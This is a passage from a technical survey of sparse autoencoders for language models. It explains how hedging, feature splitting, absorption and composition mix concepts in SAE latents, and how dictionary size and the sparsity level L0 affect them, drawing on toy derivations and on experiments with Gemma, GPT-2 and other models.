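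A child never occurs without its parent, so tilting the parent latent towards the child doesn't change which inputs it fires on. The latent does fire more strongly when both are present, which increases the L1 penalty. But in the tied example with penalty weight λ, a small tilt θ reduces squared error by 2qθ and raises the penalty by only λqθ. Preventing the tilt would require λ above 2, but at any λ above 1, a pure parent latent already adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so there is no reason to have it. At λ = 0.1, the penalty changes the best angle by less than a fifth of a degree.

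When two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent for the first includes a negative component of the second. If the second concept occurs alone, the latent's pre-activation is negative and the nonlinearity sets it to zero. If both occur, the latent fires more weakly than it would without this component. The sparsity penalty therefore does not discourage the negative component.

Even where strengthening the penalty works, the penalty can become too strong. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* argues that allowing too few active latents also causes hedging.

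### Measuring hedging in language models

The true concept directions in a language model are unknown, so nobody can measure the angle by which a latent leans toward a missing concept. Chanin and colleagues instead look at what happens to existing latents when more are added. If a latent contains part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the SAE has a separate latent for the concept. Without hedging, adding latents should leave the directions of the old ones unchanged.

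Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Train an SAE with m latents, in their experiments on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy and add 64 new latents with random directions to it.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each of the m old latents, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended SAE from its decoder direction in the extended one, with both scaled to length one. Call the difference δ.
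5. Measure how much of δ lies within the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract how much of it lies within the space spanned by 64 random directions.

The hedging degree h is the average over the old latents:

h = (1/m) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_random δᵢ‖)

Here P keeps the part of δ that lies inside the given space, and the bars denote length. Training the unextended SAE on the same tokens controls for changes that would have happened without the extension. Chanin and colleagues use decoder directions because they expect absorption to change a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

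They applied the measure to Gemma-2-2b and to Llama-3.2-1b, a small language model from Meta, using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree fell as the SAEs became wider and was especially high in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero. The layer made little difference, and L0 mattered much less than width. BatchTopK SAEs scored higher than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because L1 removes some of the hedging between positively correlated concepts.

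The blog post reports a related test in which an SAE for Gemma-2-2b started with 64 latents and grew in steps of 64 to 512. About 40 to 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. The share for the new latents also declined as the SAE grew.

These results are good evidence that old latents adjust to new ones, as hedging predicts, but they are a weaker measure of how much hedging there is. The score rises as more latents are added, until about 250 have been added. It also counts movement towards a new latent the same as movement away from it. Random directions may be too easy a baseline, because trained latents tend to follow directions in which the activations vary a lot, and chance differences between two training runs may be concentrated in those directions too.

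The derivation and the toy experiments support less hedging in wider SAEs, since fewer concepts lack a latent, but the measured decline may overstate the effect. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half, but an SAE of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. If each new latent is related to a limited number of old ones, most latents in the wide SAE would barely change, however much they hedge on concepts that are still missing. Averaging over all of them would lower the score even if the typical latent hedged just as much.

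The size of the decoder bias might indicate how much hedging there is in a finished SAE, without more training. If the bias takes in the concepts that have no latent, it should shrink as an SAE grows. In the growing SAE, it shrank only until the width reached about 2,000 to 4,000 latents and then grew again. The blog post offers a tentative explanation and leaves the question open.

### Adding one latent to a trained SAE

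In a case study of such an adjustment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents and an L1 penalty on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, then continued training both with and without one added latent. The new latent came to fire on references in HTML code to CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The team then looked for the old latent that had lost the largest component in the new latent's direction.

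The latent was for "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mainly to link CSS files but also to link other files, so CSS links are a special case of "rel". The "rel" latent had apparently included part of the "CSS" concept. If so, the smaller SAE added a little "CSS" to its reconstruction even when "rel" introduced another kind of file, and stopped doing so, at least in part, once CSS had its own latent.

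The example fits the theory well and, unlike the hedging degree, takes the direction of the change into account. But it is only one pair, which Chanin and colleagues found by searching 8,192 latents for the largest loss. They do not compare that loss with the largest one that chance would produce. A single pair also does not show how much of other concepts a typical latent takes in.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They then described latents in the small SAEs as sums of latents in the largest. One latent in the smallest SAE fires on nearly all words that start with "a". Its direction is 0.91 times that of the largest SAE's latent for "a", plus 0.11 times the one for "as", 0.08 for "ab", 0.03 for "ap" and 0.02 for "ah". If those directions are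 perpendicular, the small SAE's latent is tilted about 9 degrees from the "a" direction towards the other four, its children, as the derivation predicts for a parent latent.

One latent in their SAE with 4,096 latents mixes concepts more thoroughly. It fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers, and on a question about robots from the *Transformers* franchise that doesn't contain the word. The large SAE has separate latents for these. Such comparisons assume that the latents of the largest SAE each represent a single concept, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge by calling them proxies.

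Attempts to remove hedging give less information about its size. The blog post describes a loss that starts as squared error and later switches to plain distance. This loss removed mild hedging from artificial data but made no clear difference to SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. The post concludes that hedging in real SAEs is probably either very large or too small to notice, and the second is a serious possibility.

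### Whether real SAEs have too few latents

Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models meet both conditions for hedging: some concepts have no latent, and those concepts are correlated with others that do. The second condition is easier to accept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that concepts that occur together in text tend to be active together in the network. An exact correlation of zero would also be a coincidence. However, many correlations may be too weak for the resulting components to matter.

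The shortage of latents is harder to establish because no one knows how many concepts a language model represents. Chanin and colleagues point out that even extremely wide SAEs appear to miss some. In a test described by Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger SAE that resembled none in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. The squared error fell by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed something that the larger one captured.

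This does not mean that what it left out was a set of additional concepts. A larger SAE can also lower its error by dividing one concept among several latents, so the number of useful latents may exceed the number of concepts. Nor does a remaining error prove that latents are missing. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the share of variance that an SAE with m latents fails to explain:

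0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, so adding latents helps. But it never falls below 18.6%, a floor that comes from extrapolation. If the floor is real, no number of latents of this kind would remove it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives two possible reasons why SAEs miss structure. There may be an extraordinary number of very rare concepts, or SAEs may make wrong assumptions about how networks represent concepts. More latents would solve only the first problem.

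However, a latent can hedge whenever a correlated concept lacks its own latent, even if the SAE has more latents than concepts. Such an SAE may use many latents for variants of common concepts or leave some unused. Real SAEs are therefore much more likely to lack latents for some correlated concepts than to have fewer latents than concepts.

Some recently released SAEs are also no wider than those in which Chanin and colleagues found hedging. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba.

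Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about small dictionaries. They prove that an SAE with too few latents still approximately recovers the most common concepts, provided that its sparsity is right, its loss is close to the best possible, and no concept almost always accompanies another. The proof covers only concepts that are common relative to the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the SAE's capacity. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i², the proof guarantees recovery of only a constant times 64 concepts for an SAE with 4,096 latents, although SAEs did much better in their simulations.

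Peng and colleagues also found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of that size had a match in every larger SAE they trained. This shows that small SAEs don't consist of arbitrary mixtures. It does not rule out hedging, because they count two latents as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The leaning latent in the derivation has a cosine of 0.96 with the pure parent, so it would easily count as a match.

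A mixed latent may also describe the network accurately, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network can itself merge correlated concepts. Adding latents helps to show whether the mixing comes from the network or from the SAE. If the network's own direction for "rel" contained some "CSS", the latent for "rel" should have kept it after CSS got its own latent.

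## Large dictionaries: splitting, absorption and composition

Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging, because concepts that had no latent get their own. It also makes room for latents that represent only part of a concept or a combination of several. Training can reward such latents even when the SAE has enough latents to give every concept its own.

### When splitting is harmless

In splitting, several narrower latents in a large SAE replace one broad latent in a small one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

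*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, describes separate latents for lowercase and capital L. These are latents 7112 and 7657 of an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models.

To find such cases automatically, the team trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise a token's first letter from the activations of only k latents. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent made much difference. Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split when an extra latent raises F1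 by more than 0.03. By this measure, splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a split as a set of latents that fire on nearly separate inputs and together cover the inputs of the original latent. Such a split does little harm, because anyone who needs "starts with L" can check whether either of the two latents fires. Splitting becomes a problem when the pieces have no recognisable meaning. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where a property with only two values, concerning the order of names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with nothing apparent in common.

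A split also doesn't show that the network itself distinguishes the narrower concepts. Makelov and colleagues drew artificial data from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two concepts. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two at every penalty weight up to about 7. With more latents, more points have a latent close by, which improves the reconstruction even though the differences within a cloud are noise.

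### The arithmetic of absorption

Absorption reduces the number of active latents without reducing reconstruction accuracy. Let p be the direction of "starts with S" and c the direction of "short". Suppose p and c are perpendicular unit vectors, and both concepts have strength 1 when present. If we ignore all other concepts, the activation is p for most words starting with S and p + c for "short".

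One SAE has separate latents that write p and c. In another, one latent writes p and a merged latent writes the direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one.

| Word | Separate latents fire at | L0 | L1 | Parent and merged latent fire at | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild both activations exactly. The merged latent fires at √2, or about 1.41, because that is the length of p + c.

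The encoder can produce this pattern easily. If the parent latent has the encoder direction p − c, it activates at 1 for p and at 1 − 1 = 0 for p + c. The merged latent can use the encoder direction √2 c, which gives 0 and 1.41. Since the reconstruction is perfect either way, even a tiny sparsity penalty gives the merged version a lower loss. In hedging, by contrast, the mixed latent reduces the reconstruction error.

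Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move gradually from the separate version to the merged one. A number δ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the parent the child latent has taken over. The encoder directions are p − δc and c, and the decoder directions are p and c + δp. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the L1 penalty on "short" falls steadily from 2 to 1. It reaches 1 and not 1.41 because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. With its length fixed at one, the penalty is

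1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This L1 penalty also falls continuously as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. The number of active latents stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, so a penalty on that number, unlike L1, doesn't reward partial absorption.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family of SAEs and does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. The proof also involves no superposition, since p and c are perpendicular. Dorrell's conditions for a local minimum support the conclusion more generally, because they rule out a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs alongside a "labrador" latent. He describes two ways an SAE can avoid this pair. It can drop the "dog" latent and have one latent per breed, which is splitting, or it can keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs without a latent of their own, which is absorption. On this view, absorption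 is a kind of splitting in which one latent covers the cases the others leave out.

An SAE with a limited number of latents might absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short" or one for "small", with nearly the same loss. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that when several absorptions give similar losses, different training runs can learn different latents.

The word "absorption" does not always have this meaning. In *HiPACE* (2026), it refers to a shared latent for a family, such as "fruit", that takes the place of separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k of these children occur together and each differs from the family direction by an amount α. A single family latent then leaves an error of kα² but saves k − 1 active latents. If each active latent costs λ, the shared latent is cheaper when

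λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children and approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. The outcome is closer to hedging because the specific concepts lose their latents, whereas in the "short" example the general concept has a gap.

### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on four perpendicular concepts in a 50-dimensional space, using an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

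The team then changed the data so that the second concept (the child), still present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with the first (the parent). The parent latent kept a pure decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component of the child, so it no longer fired when both concepts were present. The child latent's decoder direction became the sum of both concepts. The two unrelated latents did not change. In the hedging experiment with a single latent, the parent latent's encoder gained a positive component of the child, so the sign of this component distinguishes absorption from hedging.

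Absorption lowers the combined average L0 of the parent and child in this data from 0.30 to 0.25, and their combined average L1 from 0.30 to 0.27. These reductions are small, but no term in the loss counteracts them.

An SAE without a penalty term can also benefit from absorption. In a second experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 concepts, with an average of two active latents allowed per input. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten concepts on 15% of inputs. An average input therefore contains 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the SAE can represent with separate latents. If the child latent also represents the parent, the average number of active latents needed falls to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the trained SAE did absorb the parent in this way.

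Complete absorption has a drawback when concepts vary in strength, because a merged latent always writes parent and child in the same proportion. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 and found what they call partial absorption:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
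| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers are consistent with a child latent that always adds about 0.78 of the parent, with the parent latent supplying the rest when more is needed. When the parent and child both have strength 1, the activations add up to 1.49, well below the 2 that separate latents would need. Counting absorption only when the parent latent does not fire at all would miss the second and third rows, where it fires at a small fraction of its normal strength.

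Absorption can also occur when the child feature does not always imply the parent. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. The child latent must then supply about a third of the parent feature, and it presumably adds nearly as much when the parent is absent.

### The latent that misses "short"

The best-documented case of absorption in a language model comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

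Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the model's full activations to find the direction that indicates a first letter S. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. The merged latent in the calculation above had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, but latent 1085 presumably also represents many other things about the word "short", so its "starts with S" component is easy to overlook. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

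The team then tested whether the language model uses this part. Each prompt listed several words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. To measure how strongly the model favoured the correct letter, they took that letter's logit (the score the model gives to a possible next token) and subtracted the average logit of the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's answers.

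Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the lead of the letter S by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The model might have been using some other property carried by the latent to spell the word, so Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the experiment. Setting the remainder to zero had no significant effect. The model was relying on the small S component, which is strong evidence for absorption in this latent.

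### How often absorption occurs

To look for absorption in many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they compute as follows:

1. For each letter, find the latent, or the set of split latents, that best detects it.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but a probe trained on the full activation recognises the letter.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the lead of the correct letter would fall if each latent were set to zero.
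4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens on which the full probe recognises the letter. If the latents miss more than 200 tokens for a letter, the team tests a random sample of 200 of them.

Absorption appeared in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It occurred in TopK SAEs as well as those with an L1 penalty. Average rates reached about 0.35. They were higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. A wider SAE probably has more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the first-letter feature for its word. L0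 also affects how precisely and completely the letter latents track their letters.

The thresholds in the fourth step are judgement calls, although Chanin and colleagues report that a range of values gives similar results. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or the parent latent still fires weakly. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has estimated how often the metric gives false positives. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

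The absorption rate doesn't count cases where the parent latent fires weakly, which also affects comparisons between SAEs. If raising L0 makes an inactive parent latent fire weakly, the rate falls even though the child latent still supplies most of the parent's direction. Some of the apparent improvement at higher L0 may therefore be a change from complete to partial absorption.

Absorption could also explain why interventions succeed on some words and fail on others. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for the true letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter, to try to change which letter the model named. This worked better with SAEs of about 16,000 latents than with those of about 65,000. Even with the smaller SAEs, the edit completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others.

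*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* disputes that absorption generally involves a parent feature and a child feature. The study examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent closest to "starts with S" missed 682 tokens. On 306 of those tokens, a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead, but it also fired on "estanding", which does not start with S.

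The paper reports that 99.99% of absorbing latents are not nested within their parent latent. This follows largely from the definition, since the parent latent does not fire where an absorbing latent does. A more informative result is that half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter in question. Many of these latents represent a word or stem, often together with its translations. Each accounts for only about 1% of the parent's misses, but together they account for 50 to 71%.

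The study also found that the latent chosen for a letter closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Many letter latents seem to represent something like "this letter near the start of the token". If so, some of the words on which a latent seems to wrongly stay silent may not be examples of the concept it represents. This weakens the case for expecting a "starts with S" latent to fire on every such word, but the result of the experiment on "short" still holds, because the model demonstrably got the letter from another latent.

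In TopK SAEs, moreover, the parent latent usually had a positive pre-activation on the tokens it missed, and failed to fire only because k other latents had higher ones. As the number of active latents (L0) grew, the probability of the parent firing given that the child fired rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The paper describes the result at the highest L0 values as polysemanticity, so avoiding absorption by raising L0 can lead to another kind of mixing.

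### Composition of independent concepts

A latent can also combine concepts when neither implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. As with "short", L0 falls from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41, and reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

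The larger SAE has no latent for "blue", so someone looking for that concept would have to assemble it from three latents.

Composition requires many latents. If an input has four independent properties with ten possible values each, an SAE can represent every value separately with 40 latents, four of them active per input. Giving each combination its own latent reduces the active latents to one per input but requires 10,000 latents. A smaller SAE can still reduce the average number of active latents by adding latents for only the most common combinations.

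Suppose the SAE with six latents gains a seventh for blue squares. The "blue" and "square" latents can then stop firing on blue squares, for instance if the "blue" latent's encoder direction is "blue" minus "square". The "blue" latent would still fire on blue circles and blue triangles, so it would have the same kind of unexplained gap as under absorption, even though "blue" and "square" are independent concepts.

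With an L1 penalty, this process has no natural end. Dorrell shows that an SAE with unlimited latents can minimise its loss by using at most one latent per input. If two latents with different directions fire at strengths a and b, their contributions add up to a vector shorter than a + b. A single latent pointing along this vector reconstructs the input equally well with a lower penalty. The SAE therefore needs a latent for every distinct direction from the decoder bias to the data, except for inputs so close to the bias that reconstructing them would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than there are distinct activations, so they are far from this limit, but the argument shows that widening an SAE does not by itself lead towards a fixed set of concepts.

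### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic (no latent divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same L1 penalty and compared them using a method called SAE stitching.

In stitching, researchers add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. Leask and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the highest cosine similarity between the new latent's decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They call latents with a similarity below 0.7 novel latents, and these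 tended to reduce the error. Latents above 0.7, which they call reconstruction latents, tended to increase the error but can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE. For a pair of Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest SAE, which had 768 latents. Chance differences between training runs explain little of this, because when two SAEs were the same size, about 94% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Because stitching measures the effect on reconstructions, it gives good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete.

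The team also swapped whole groups of similar latents between SAEs, which almost always lowered L0. Much of the larger SAEs' gain therefore came from describing the same information more sparsely. Some of the groups were simple splits, but other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as we would expect from composition.

| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error |
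|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The overall L0 rose at first and then changed little with width. It was 43.9 at both 12,288 and 98,304 latents and slightly lower in between, while the error fell by 22% from the smaller size to the larger. The stitching experiments suggest that two effects offset each other, since swaps lowered L0 and novel latents raised it. L0 can therefore stay nearly constant even when there is a good deal of splitting and composition.

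### Decomposing a latent with a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of the language model's activations. The training examples were the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and learned to reconstruct each direction from a few of them, four on average.

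The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its direction decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, and a broad group of activities and actions. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

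Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to test whether such decompositions are informative. They gave it descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the four wrong options described random latents, so a single correct hint such as "science" would often have been enough.

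The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents in smaller ones and that no dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic units. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their tests on eight classification datasets, dictionary size affected the accuracy of single-latent probes differently for each dataset.

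### Whether a decomposable latent is mixed

Leask and colleagues report that the meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it clearly found structure in them. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. Training the meta-latents would raise this figure, but hardly to 55%. Latents with related meanings therefore share components of their directions.

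A latent can share components with other latents and still represent a single concept, so its decoder direction alone cannot show whether it is a composition. Suppose GPT-2 has no separate concept of Einstein and represents him by adding its directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". A latent that fires only on Einstein would then be a composition, and its decoder direction would be the sum of those three directions. Now suppose GPT-2 does have a distinct concept of Einstein, but its direction lies close to those of other scientists and other Germans, perhaps because the network makes similar predictions about them. A perfect latent for this one concept would have the same kind of decoder direction, and a meta-SAE would decompose it in the same way.

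The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so the remainder of a typical direction is about two-thirds as long as the direction itself. The remainder of the Einstein direction might represent Einstein alone, or it might consist of further shared concepts that the meta-SAE could not include with only four meta-latents per direction. Some of the components it did find look more like associations than parts. For example, the Android direction has a component for Californian cities, where many technology companies have offices, but those cities are not part of what Android is.

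Peng and colleagues describe the latents of small SAEs as sums of latents from a large one. For example, a latent for "a" contained small amounts of "as" and "ab". Leask and colleagues do the reverse, describing the latents of a large SAE as sums of directions much like those in a small one. If being decomposable showed that a latent is not basic, neither the small SAEs' latents nor the large ones' would be basic.

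A better test would examine how the language model uses the components. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. As in the second ablation on "short", researchers could remove the "German" component from the Einstein latent's decoder direction and check whether the model becomes less likely to give his country of birth while still naming his profession. They could then remove the "scientist" component and check for the opposite effect. If each removal affected only the matching answers, the model would be using separate concepts from the latent, as it used the letter S from the latent for "short". If removing either component damaged all answers about Einstein to a similar degree, the latent would more likely represent a single concept whose direction resembles those of its neighbours.

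## How many latents may fire: the sparsity setting

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its dictionary size and its L0, the average number of active latents. Researchers set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and through the weight of the sparsity penalty in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. They have mostly treated the choice as a trade-off between a shorter description of each activation at lower L0 and a more accurate reconstruction at higher L0. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. They find that an SAE trained with L0 below or above that value mixes concepts, even if it has enough latents for all of them.

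### A slight shortage among five concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five concepts with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each concept is present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. They call this average the true L0. One concept, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. The team trained another with an L0 of 1.8 and started it at the correct solution, so a bad starting point could not explain any mixing. Training still moved it away from that solution. The latents for the four concepts other than concept A each gained a positive component of A, but no component of one another. When the team made A negatively correlated with the other four, those latents gained a negative component of A instead.

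With an L0 of 1.8, about one in ten occurrences of a concept has no active latent of its own. If the latent for concept B also adds a little of concept A to the reconstruction, the SAE's error is smaller when it leaves out the latent for A on inputs that contain both. This form of hedging comes from the limit on how many latents may fire at once, whereas hedging in a small dictionary comes from a missing latent.

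Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the pure solution is unstable in this situation for a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder share weights. Suppose the latent for concept i also points slightly towards concept j, so its direction is i + εj, scaled to length one. The table shows the squared error on inputs where this latent fires, if both concepts have strength 1 when present.

| Situation | Error of the pure latent | Error at ε = 0.1 |
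|---|---|---|
| j is present, but its latent doesn't fire | 1 | 0.802 |
| j is present, and both latents fire | 0 | 0.020 |
| j is absent | 0 | 0.010 |

The saving in the first row is roughly proportional to ε, while the costs in the other two rows are roughly proportional to ε². A small enough lean therefore reduces the average error, however rare the first situation is. So if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE may represent at once, the pure SAE is not even a local minimum of the error.

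The proof does not fully match the experiment. It implies a positive component for every pair of concepts that the limit affects, correlated or not. A remark after the proof attributes negative components to negative correlation, but the strengths in the formula are always positive, so it cannot produce negative components. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the difference, since adding a bias to the earlier example of ships and the sea made the mixing follow the correlation.

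Negative components may be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative "Harry Potter" component.

### Fifty concepts at three settings

In a larger experiment, the team used 50 concepts in a 100-dimensional space, with random positive and negative correlations between them. The most common concept was present on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

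With 11 latents allowed to fire, the SAE recovered every concept. With 5, all of its latents were mixed, and those for the most common concepts were the worst affected. With 18, it also learned mixed latents, but many others were still correct.

This difference makes sense because training rewards mixing when L0 is low and merely allows it when L0 is high. An SAE with latents to spare can rebuild an activation exactly in many ways. In the earlier example with two concepts, three mixed latents rebuilt every combination of A and B but needed two active latents for A alone. A strict limit on active latents would rule that solution out, but under a loose limit it has the same error as the pure solution, so training favors neither.

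Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. One SAE started at 20 and another at 2, and both moved gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started too high learned the correct concepts, but the one that started too low still had many incorrect latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the latents learned at a low L0 sit in a local minimum, which training cannot easily leave even after L0 is corrected. The last phase was short, so longer training might have fixed more of these latents. Even so, when the right L0 is unknown, it seems safer to start too high and lower it than to start too low.

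### Why the usual plot rejects the correct SAE

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they prefer the design with lower error at a given L0. Cunningham et al. and Rajamanoharan et al. both evaluated their SAEs this way.

With artificial data, we can check whether such a plot identifies the right SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand whose encoder and decoder directions matched those of the 50 concepts, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its average squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88. The trained SAE with the same L0, in which every latent was mixed, had an error of 2.73.

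The correct dictionary does badly here because it has to leave out about six of the eleven concepts on an average input, and each missing concept adds about 0.8 to the error. The mixed SAE also has only five active latents, but each writes parts of several concepts that are likely to be present, which removes 44% of the error. The mixed SAE would look clearly better on a plot of error against L0, and the same was true at every L0 below 11 that the team tried. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents hardly resembled the concepts and still had the lower error.

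A comparison at low L0 would therefore count against a training method that always found the true concepts. The simplified model of Mencattini and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because in it purer SAEs have a higher error at the same rate.

The plots still show how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. They are not misleading near the true L0, where the trained SAE matched the correct one. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so readers cannot tell which part of a plot to trust. A new design that reconstructs activations best at an L0 of 20 may have learned better latents, or its latents may mix concepts in ways that reduce reconstruction error more.

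### Estimating L0 from the decoder

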